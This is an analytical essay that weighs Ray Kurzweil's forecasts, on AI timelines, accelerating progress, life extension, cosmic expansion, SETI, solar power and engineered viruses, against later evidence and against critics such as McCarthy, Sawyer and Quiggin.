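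### The 19th century against the 20th

McCarthy denied that progress was accelerating. He said life changed faster in the 19th century than in the 20th. At the start of the 19th, crossing the American continent took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railroad. Armies fought the battle of New Orleans in 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed the peace treaty (McCarthy said the war had been over for six), because the news hadn't reached them. By 1870 a telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. The century also brought anesthesia, the germ theory of disease, electric light and the first cars. He granted the 20th century antibiotics, the pill, television, mass air travel and the internet, but thought people would find a month without its inventions much less stressful than a month without those of the 19th.

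McCarthy's test favors older inventions because newer ones depend on them: anyone who gives up electricity gives up the internet too. A month is also too short to miss antibiotics, unless one catches a serious infection. But Kurzweil's position is much harder to believe. If progress has doubled every decade since 1800, the 20th century contained about a thousand times as much of it as the 19th. The railroad, the telegraph and anesthesia amount to more than a thousandth of what came after.

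Economic records suggest that change was fastest between the periods the two men favored. Robert Gordon (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, argues that the century after 1870 transformed American life in a way that could happen only once. By his estimates, economic growth from better methods, rather than from more labor and equipment, averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, and about a third of that from 1970 to 2014. Most of the great inventions date from the 19th century, as McCarthy said, but most people benefited from them in the 20th. Electric light existed in the 1890s, for example, yet about half of American homes still lacked electricity in the mid-1920s.

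Life expectancy, a measure Kurzweil himself uses, supports his case better. In the Kurzweil conversation he says that it rose by a few days a year in the 18th century, a few weeks a year in the 19th, and more than a hundred days a year by 2001. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he put life expectancy at 35 years in 1800, 40 in 1900 and nearly 80 now. On those figures, it rose much more in the 20th century than in the 19th.

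But Kurzweil also expected gains in life expectancy to keep accelerating. In the conversation he predicted that within ten years, by about 2011, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In Barcelona he said that people who look after their health regain up to four months of life expectancy a year, and he moved the date for regaining a full year to 2032. Four months is only slightly more than the hundred days a year he started from. In the United States, life expectancy rose from about 77 in 2001 to about 79 in 2024, or roughly a month a year.

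Computers became enormously cheaper over the same period, so cheaper computing evidently doesn't produce an equal change in how people live. The economist John Quiggin considered this question in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he reposted in October 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says the part most relevant to the current debate is about Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, which is how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If a household spends five percent of its income on computing, the price falls to nothing, and the household does only what it did before, it is five percent better off, however many doublings engineers have achieved. Computing changes life further only when people find new uses for it, and chip prices don't predict how quickly that will happen.

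Progress in chips has become harder to sustain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady because companies kept hiring more of them. This is evidence against the idea that technology speeds up simply by building on its own results, at least while people do the research. If machines can do it instead, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and the acceleration Kurzweil predicts might still happen. McCarthy wouldn't necessarily have disagreed, since he said that no law of diminishing returns was at work and that the slower century was "just how it worked out".

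### The date of 2029

Kurzweil has been remarkably consistent about when machines will match people. He says in the conversation that his 1980s book put it between 2020 and 2050. In 1999 he settled on 2029, and in 2001 he told Lanier to expect the software around 2030. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, has him still holding to about 2029. (Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, writes that he tied the 1999 forecast to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. That is probably a slip, since his estimate for the brain in 2001 was 20,000 times higher.)

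Few experts agreed with Kurzweil at the time. In Barcelona he recalled a conference at Stanford in 2000 where about 80 percent of several hundred AI researchers expected human-level AI but thought it would take a hundred years. McCarthy's reply suggests the mood was much as he describes. Kurzweil was willing to bet on his date. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Two weeks after McCarthy's reply, Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered what he called the classic arguments against such machines.

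By December 2026, 2029 no longer looks early to many people in the industry. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports a podcast in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" and spoke of models becoming much smarter than people. Altman has products to sell, and the word has no agreed threshold. Quiggin is still doubtful, and jokes in his subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI, which was 30 years away in 1999 and is now three. (It fits his forecast about life expectancy rather well.)

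Whether he wins will depend partly on the definition of human-level AI. In the October 2024 interview, he said it must equal or beat any human at everything humans can do. A machine could transform most office work without meeting that very high standard.

Even if Kurzweil's date proves right, that won't show that his method was sound. He expected brain-scale hardware to cost $1,000 by about 2020, and the software to come from a detailed study of the brain. The hardware was late, and companies made up for it by spending heavily on chips. The software came mainly from training neural networks on what people had written.

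Still, Kurzweil was right about self-organizing methods, which McCarthy mostly passed over. Nobody has formalized common sense as McCarthy hoped, yet language models handle penguins and chickens easily. McCarthy noted in his slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how, but he didn't make this the center of his work.

McCarthy's own forecast of five to 500 years runs from 2007 to 2502, and almost anything that happens will fall inside that range. The forecast honestly reflected how little he thought anyone knew, but it was useless for planning, whereas people who took 2029 seriously in 2002 would have had a reason to start thinking early about what such machines might do.

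### Destiny and happenstance

Sawyer objects to a sentence near the end of the conversation, where Kurzweil says that ever faster progress and exponential growth in the power of intelligence are "part of our destiny", and evolution's too. Sawyer calls this "much closer to religious dogma than a statement of fact". He points out that in evolutionary terms humans are no more successful than viruses or bacteria, and may be less so when measured by total weight or chance of lasting. He thinks it is too early to say whether primate intelligence will survive, given the damage people do to their environment. He also mentions the iridium layer at the end of the Cretaceous, left by the asteroid that struck around the time the dinosaurs died out.

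Sawyer is right about the biology. Bacteria outweigh humans more than a thousandfold, and most lineages have survived for hundreds of millions of years without evolving high intelligence. Kurzweil largely concedes the point in the same conversation when he says that humans became the first species to create technology "by happenstance of evolution". He then corrects himself and says that there were others, but only one survived. If the other toolmaking species died out, humans have little reason to think that their own success was destined.

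The word "religious" might not have offended Kurzweil. He had told Lanier that evolution moves toward greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, that people have described God as having these qualities without limit, and that evolution is therefore moving in "a spiritual direction". This is a view about what is good, which the fossil record cannot establish. Other enthusiasts were more open about their starting point. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), which Kurzweil's website published a month before Sawyer's reply, the transhumanist Max More says he has always felt dissatisfied with human limits. Calling such a wish destiny leaves no room to discuss whether to share it.

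Kurzweil did tell Lanier that "the story of the twenty-first century has not yet been written" and that he considered no particular story inevitable, only that evolution would continue at its exponential pace. He may have meant that the pace is fixed but the outcome is open. That would partly answer Sawyer's complaint that decisions will shape the near future, but not the problem of the asteroid, which could also end the acceleration. It also doesn't fit the conversation, where he describes one particular outcome, human-level machines, as the "inevitable end result of thousands of little steps".

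### Stones in a stream

Kurzweil has more practical reasons for thinking that nobody will stop the technology. He says thousands of companies, rather than a single laboratory, are moving toward human-level AI, each by working on the next version of a product. Each step is conservative and sensible, but together the steps lead to something remarkable. A company that stopped out of concern for the distant consequences would go out of business. He also thinks it would be wrong to tell millions of cancer patients that society is canceling their cure because terrorists might misuse the same knowledge.

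He was arguing partly with Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a 2000 *Wired* article, Joy had warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves out of control, and had urged people to give up some lines of research. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, shares Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and calls the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos shortsighted for dismissing it, but rejects relinquishing "certain kinds of knowledge" as the remedy. He and Joy later jointly proposed defenses against viruses. Kurzweil's economic argument shows why Sun couldn't stop alone, but not that governments couldn't stop all the companies at once, which would leave none of them at a disadvantage.

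He compares ethical debates to stones in a stream, with the water running around them, and says they haven't held up any of the new biological technologies "for one week". But biologists themselves held one up for seven months. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers waited until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and then went ahead.

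The stem-cell dispute, which Kurzweil mentions, is a closer test. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. If Kurzweil spoke before then, he may have been right at the time, but by March 2002 the limits had been in force for seven months. They lasted until President Obama lifted them in March 2009, and only about 21 of the permitted lines turned out to be usable. But the rule never banned the research, and private and state money remained available. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for it. The research did continue despite the limits, but more slowly and at greater expense than Kurzweil allowed.

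He also predicted how scientists would get around the controversy, which is among the best forecasts in the conversation. They would turn a skin cell into any kind of cell by adding a mixture of proteins, without using an embryo. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and in 2007 Yamanaka's team and James Thomson's did the same with human cells. They added genes instead of proteins and produced stem cells, not the fertilized egg he described, but he had the main idea. Takahashi and Yamanaka started from 24 candidate genes that they picked largely because embryonic stem cells depend on them, so a complete ban on embryo research might have blocked this discovery too. Kurzweil wanted to send young heart cells through his bloodstream until they replaced his 53-year-old heart, which doctors still can't do.

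### Pausing and pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he hadn't signed. He found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical, and said that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that didn't. He also cited AI's benefits for medicine, education and renewable energy, and thought people could address the signers' concerns in a more tailored way.

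More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories didn't pause. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because competition was too intense. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped. This supports what Kurzweil said about companies in 2001. But people who feel trapped in a race would presumably welcome a rule that slowed everyone down, so their failure to pause is poor evidence that nobody can slow the race.

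By the end of 2026, Altman was asking for such limits. In the podcast that Sanders reports, he said that governments will have to cap how intelligent models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict what happens. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself without human help, and said his confidence that nothing would go wrong was "not super-high". He admitted this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". A cap would be difficult to write because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and Kurzweil's complaint about vagueness would apply to it as much as to the 2023 letter.

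Kurzweil is less worried about machines that improve themselves. When his interviewer asked in October 2024 whether they would cause a sudden explosion of intelligence, he said no, because growth would be exponential and would only seem sudden. Asked in Barcelona whether people would keep control of AI, he replied that online information was getting more positive and that new problems bring more powerful methods for solving them. His answer may hold for errors that people have time to notice and correct, but Altman wants limits because he fears that self-improving systems won't leave people that time.

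## The 2002 talk and the answers to the annual questions

Sawyer had brought up the asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous to show that nature could cut human history short. Four months later, in July 2002, Kurzweil used asteroids to argue the opposite. He was speaking at a meeting that Brockman held with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cosmologists Alan Guth and Paul Steinhardt, and Seth Lloyd, a physicist who treats the universe as a giant computer. Edge published his talk, "The Intelligent Universe", that November. Kurzweil admitted that nobody was ready for a big asteroid yet, but he said that by the time one came, people would see it and "blast it out of the sky". In September 2022, NASA tested deflecting an asteroid instead. It crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 meters wide (the Cretaceous asteroid was about ten kilometers wide), and shortened its orbit around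 a larger asteroid by 33 minutes.

Kurzweil complained that cosmologists leave intelligence out of their forecasts, although he expects it to grow until it decides what happens to the universe. He had a similar complaint about the physicist Stephen Wolfram, whose book *A New Kind of Science* had just come out. Wolfram studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change color by simple fixed rules, and argued that programs like these explain the complexity of nature. Kurzweil replied that they produce random-looking patterns, but that Wolfram had never run one long enough to see complexity grow. He said that getting from patterns to minds takes evolution. His criticism is fair as a description of the pictures in the book, but some automata can carry out any computation, including a simulation of evolution, given the right starting cells.

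### Filling the universe in 300 years

Computing can expand inward, by using smaller pieces of matter, or outward, by using more matter. Kurzweil expects the inward expansion to meet a barrier somewhere below the size of molecules. He says that by some time in the 22nd century, machines will have used nearly all the available matter and energy in the solar system, and intelligence will then spread outward.

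To estimate how long intelligence would need to fill the universe, Kurzweil starts from the growth of computing capacity, which he puts at a factor of a thousand per decade. Over 30 decades, capacity would grow by a factor of (10³)³⁰, or 10⁹⁰. Lloyd had estimated that all the particles in the universe represent about 10⁹⁰ bits. Kurzweil concludes that intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years.

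The calculation compares a growth factor with a number of bits, but people already had very roughly 10²⁰ bits of storage in 2002. A growth factor of 10⁷⁰ would therefore be enough, and at his rate that takes only about 233 years. The rate isn't absurd, since newly sold AI computing capacity has lately grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would be nearly ten-thousandfold in a decade.

Distance rules out the 300 years. On Kurzweil's schedule, the expansion beyond the solar system starts within 200 years, which leaves it about a century. At the speed of light, it would cover 100 light-years in that time and reach perhaps 15,000 stars, out of a hundred billion or more in the Milky Way alone. The expansion also could not stay exponential, because the volume within reach grows only as the cube of the time. After a century of travel, that volume would take another 26 years to double, and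 after a thousand years, another 260. Because the universe is expanding ever faster, nothing that leaves Earth now could ever reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see.

Kurzweil acknowledges this. He says that the spread will be slow if the speed of light is a real barrier, and gives the 300-year figure only if it isn't, adding that "this particular point is a conjecture". He hopes for shortcuts through the extra dimensions that Guth and Steinhardt had discussed. He correctly rejects one popular candidate, the instant link between entangled quantum particles, because it transmits only randomness and can't carry a message.

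### Ways around the speed of light

In 2005, Edge asked contributors what they believed to be true but couldn't prove. Kurzweil answered that people "will find ways to circumvent the speed of light" as a limit on communication.

Kurzweil suggests the speed of light may not be a fixed limit. Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson, physicists at Los Alamos, studied the remains of a natural nuclear reactor that ran in West Africa two billion years ago. They calculated that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 10⁸. Kurzweil takes this to mean that light has sped up. If changing conditions did that, he says, engineers might learn to do it on a larger scale, just as they used a slight difference in air pressure above and below a wing to make aircraft fly.

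Even if the finding were correct, the speed of light, about 300 million meters per second, would have increased by only about 13 meters per second over two billion years. In 2006 Lamoreaux and two colleagues reanalyzed the reactor with more realistic models and found no change. Physicists using atomic clocks have since ruled out a steady drift even a tenth as fast.

Kurzweil's other suggestion is wormholes, tunnels that would provide short routes between distant places. In 1988, Kip Thorne and two students described what it would take to hold one open. Kurzweil points out that it could be microscopic, since people would need to send only nanobots and the software to run them. He doesn't mention that the wormhole would need matter with negative energy, which nobody knows how to make in quantity. Thorne and his students also showed that a wormhole could be turned into a time machine, which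 many physicists take as a sign that such wormholes are impossible.

He argues that if even a subtle way around the limit exists, a sufficiently intelligent civilization will find it. That may well be true, but intelligence doesn't affect whether such a way exists.

### The empty sky

Kurzweil ended the 2002 talk by predicting that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, would fail. The searchers reason that there are so many planets that millions of civilizations should exist, even if they are very rare. Kurzweil argues that these civilizations would have arisen at different times over billions of years, so those ahead of humanity would mostly be ahead by millions of years or more. He thinks a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to filling its part of the cosmos with intelligence. Millions should therefore have done so long ago, and astronomers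 would have noticed. One civilization might decide to hide, but he doesn't believe that every one of them would.

For 2008, Edge asked contributors what they had changed their minds about. In *SETI*, Kurzweil (2008) answered that he no longer believed the galaxy had many advanced civilizations, though he had already rejected that belief in 2002. He cited Carl Sagan's estimate of a million such civilizations and Frank Drake's of 10,000. Searchers compare their work to looking for a needle in a haystack, but Kurzweil wrote that an advanced civilization would produce "trillions of trillions of needles". He concluded that other civilizations "don't exist".

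The forecast has held so far. Radio astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the possible frequencies and directions, but that matters little to an argument about civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies for the waste heat such a civilization would give off is better evidence. It found no clear case of a civilization capturing most of its galaxy's starlight.

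The silence could also be evidence against Kurzweil's view. It implies that almost no civilizations have filled their surroundings, either because few arise or because few of those that arise expand that far. Kurzweil infers that few arise, because his law of accelerating returns makes him sure that a large share of them would expand. Someone who is surer that civilizations are common should infer instead that exponential growth nearly always stops, and that humans should expect theirs to stop too. The silence alone can't settle which inference is right.

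But the conclusion that humans are alone doesn't really need his law. Estimates like Sagan's multiply several factors that nobody knows, especially the chance that life starts on a suitable planet. Suppose this chance is equally likely to be one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10³⁰, and the universe has 10²² suitable planets. This gives an average forecast of 500 billion planets with life, but an even chance that Earth is the only one.

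Kurzweil grants that an ordinary planet seems very unlikely to be ahead of the rest of the universe. He answers with the anthropic principle, the idea that people shouldn't be surprised to find conditions that allow them to exist, because nobody could observe any others. Just as people find themselves in a universe whose laws of physics look finely tuned for life, he says, humans are "here in the lead", since otherwise "we wouldn't be having this conversation".

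But the millionth civilization could discuss its place in the universe just as well as the first, whereas a universe without life would have no observers. For this step to work, he would have to add that early civilizations take over the planets around them before anybody else evolves there, so that every young civilization finds its sky empty. But an empty sky shows only that nobody older has arrived yet. If nothing can travel faster than light, older civilizations could be expanding billions of light-years away, and neither their ships nor their light would have reached Earth.

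His conjecture that civilizations might get around the speed-of-light limit makes the problem worse. If they can, a single older civilization anywhere would have reached Earth within centuries of learning how. Humans would have to be the first in the entire universe, not just in their own region. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that a way around the limit exists.

In the 2008 answer, Kurzweil also lowered his estimate for the world's machines at the start of the century from 10²⁰ calculations per second to 10¹⁷. The lower figure fits his crossover date of 2030 much better, because with thousandfold growth per decade, machines would close the billionfold gap to humanity's 10²⁶ in thirty years. He forecast 10⁶⁹ calculations per second by the end of the 21st century. Lloyd has calculated that a kilogram of matter can't perform more than about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per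 second, even if all its mass turns into energy. Kurzweil's figure would therefore require at least the entire mass of an asteroid a hundred kilometers wide.

### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil answered the annual question at least seven times, every year from 2002 to 2008. (He is on the contributor lists for Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) and *What Are the Pressing Scientific Issues for the Nation and the World* (2003), but not the list for *What Will Change Everything?* (2009).) Most of his answers are about nearer things than galaxies. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) repeated that a person is a pattern and said that all the particles in his body and brain had changed within a month. That is an overstatement, since tooth enamel and the DNA in most neurons of the cortex last a lifetime.

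In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) proposes that evolution increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. The purpose of a living thing is to survive, and that of a program that evolves trading strategies is to make money. This names the missing unit of progress, but nobody can measure progress with it because the two purposes have no common scale.

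Kurzweil (2006) answered Edge's request for dangerous ideas with *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*. He wrote that biology was becoming an information technology whose power doubled every year, so radical life extension was "only a couple of decades away", which would be about now. He calls the point at which people gain a year of life expectancy for every year they live "longevity escape velocity". In the "Singularity" conversation he had expected it by about 2011, and in the Barcelona talk, in *Ray Kurzweil*, he expected it by about 2032. He said in the talk that it would "solve aging as we know it", though people could still die in accidents.

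World life expectancy rose from about 67 years in 2001 to about 73 in 2024, or roughly a hundred days a year. That is the pace he started from, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the gain came from fewer deaths among children, which does not extend the life of a man of 53. The remaining life expectancy of people his own age is more relevant to him. Americans aged 65 could expect about 18 more years in 2001 and just under 20 in 2024, a gain of less than a month a year.

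An adult's risk of dying within the year doubles about every eight years. To keep that risk constant as people grow older, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year, indefinitely. In rich countries, it has usually cut the rate by 1 or 2 percent a year.

Kurzweil also expected computerized nanobots to treat disease from inside the bloodstream. He cited a scientist who had cured diabetes in rats with tiny devices whose pores released insulin and blocked antibodies. But those devices were capsules that relied on the size of their pores, not programmable robots. Nineteen years later, he told an audience in Barcelona that he controls his diabetes with an artificial pancreas that he wears outside his body.

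Kurzweil dismissed the fear that longer lives would overcrowd the planet, arguing that technology grows faster than population. He has a good case about population. If nobody died and the number of births each year stayed the same, the population would take about 62 years to double, which would eventually be a serious problem but not a sudden one. His claim about technology depends on tabletop machines that could assemble almost any product from molecules, and nobody has built one.

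### Confidence, optimism and hope

In January 2007 Edge asked contributors what they were optimistic about. In *Ray Kurzweil responds to John Brockman's "The Edge" Annual Question of 2007*, Kurzweil (2007) ranked his expectations by how sure he was of them. He was confident that information technology would solve the problems of energy, health and poverty within twenty years. He was optimistic that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe, but only hopeful that the world would continue to avoid another attack on the scale of September 11, 2001. No terrorist attack since then has killed as many people, so this hope has proved more accurate than some of his confident predictions.

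Kurzweil wrote that solar power met one part in a thousand of the world's energy needs and that its share doubled every two years. Ten doublings over 20 years would multiply that share by 1,024, so solar would meet all needs by January 2027. He also expected those needs to triple, so solar output would have to grow about 3,000-fold to meet them.

In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Most energy doesn't reach people as electricity, so this was a little over 1 percent of total energy, or nearly 3 percent counting the fuel that power stations would have burned instead. The share has grown since, but it won't reach 100 percent by next month.

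His growth rate was nearly right, however. Panels produced about 8 terawatt-hours in 2007 and about 2,100 in 2024, so output doubled every 2.1 years. His starting point was wrong, since 8 terawatt-hours was only about one part in 17,000 of the world's energy. If output kept doubling at that pace, it would match today's total energy use in the late 2030s. He said in Barcelona that solar was on track to dominate within a decade.

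He was also wrong about how it would happen. He expected nano-engineered panels, with nanotechnology-based fuel cells to store the power. Manufacturers, mostly in China, instead made ordinary silicon panels cheap by producing them in enormous numbers, and power companies store the electricity in batteries. (In 2003 he had wanted fuel cells to run on methanol and similar fuels made from coal and shale oil.)

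Kurzweil did better on genomes. Sequencing one cost about $9 million when he wrote, and he expected genetic technologies to become a thousand times more powerful in ten years. By 2017 the cost had fallen nearly ten-thousandfold, to about $1,000, and the newest machines bring it to around $100. But he also said that those ten years would transform people's ability to turn off disease and aging, and they didn't. Scientists often don't know what to change in a genome they can now sequence. He had particular hopes for RNA interference, a way to block the messenger RNA that genes produce, and American regulators approved the first drug of that kind in 2018, for a rare nerve disease.

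His forecast about poverty came partly true. He said that the poverty rate in Asia had halved in ten years and "at current rates" would fall by 90 percent in the next ten, although continuing at the same pace would only halve it again. Extreme poverty fell by roughly 90 percent in East Asia but more slowly in South Asia. He credited information technology, but in China, where most of the fall took place, farm reforms and factory jobs probably did far more.

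### Bombs, viruses and what is missing

In his 2007 answer, Kurzweil named two existential threats, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He thought people had half forgotten the first. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in 2007, but many are still ready to launch within minutes. The second threat is a virus engineered to be deadlier, more contagious or, worst of all, "stealthy", so that it spreads widely before anybody notices.

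Kurzweil and Bill Joy, who had earlier called for giving up some lines of research, proposed a rapid-response system against such viruses. It would detect a new virus, sequence it, design a vaccine or an RNA-interference drug, and start production within days. Kurzweil thought this feasible because sequencing had become so fast, but he overstated how long HIV had taken to sequence. He gave the time as 15 years in 2006 and as five years in 2007. French researchers isolated the virus in 1983, and laboratories published its full sequence less than two years later. SARS took 31 days to sequence in 2003, which is about 180 times faster than HIV by his 2006 figure and about 20 times faster by the actual one.

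The COVID-19 pandemic showed in 2020 how much of the plan was realistic. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the virus on 11 January, and Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January, so Kurzweil was right to say in Barcelona that it took two days. But the first volunteer received a dose in March, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence came out. Most of that time went into trials on tens of thousands of people, a step he hadn't mentioned. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed to cut the interval to 100 days, and the G7 governments backed this goal, which is ambitious but still far longer than "a matter of days".

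Fast design also doesn't help until somebody notices the virus. HIV, a stealthy natural virus, had spread among people for decades before American doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981.

Kurzweil had addressed the trials earlier, in his answer to the 2003 question, which asked for scientific advice to President Bush. He wrote that bioterrorists don't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while the people developing the defenses do. He wanted the president to persuade the public to accept more risk. He argued that defenders had kept up with computer viruses because nobody regulated their software, and that those viruses were "at worst a nuisance". But in 2017 one such virus, WannaCry, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The comparison was also weak because a vaccine, unlike a bad software update, can't be removed once it has been given. In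 2020 governments and companies achieved much of the speed he wanted without skipping the trials. They ran the stages side by side, and governments paid for doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked.

In 2006 he had named another danger, nanotechnology that copies itself, and expected it to become feasible in the late 2020s. He had explained the date in the 2002 talk, where he said a Nobel Prize-winning biologist had told him and Joy that such machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take that long at the present rate of progress, but he calculated that if the rate doubled every decade, they would take only 25 years and arrive in 2027. As of December 2026, nobody has come close to building such a machine.

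Neither list includes hostile AI. Kurzweil wrote in 2007 that all these technologies have "existential downsides", which presumably include hostile AI, but he didn't single it out, even though he expected machines to match people by 2029. The most likely reason is that he never thought of AI as separate from people. He told the Barcelona audience that it was "coming from within humanity".
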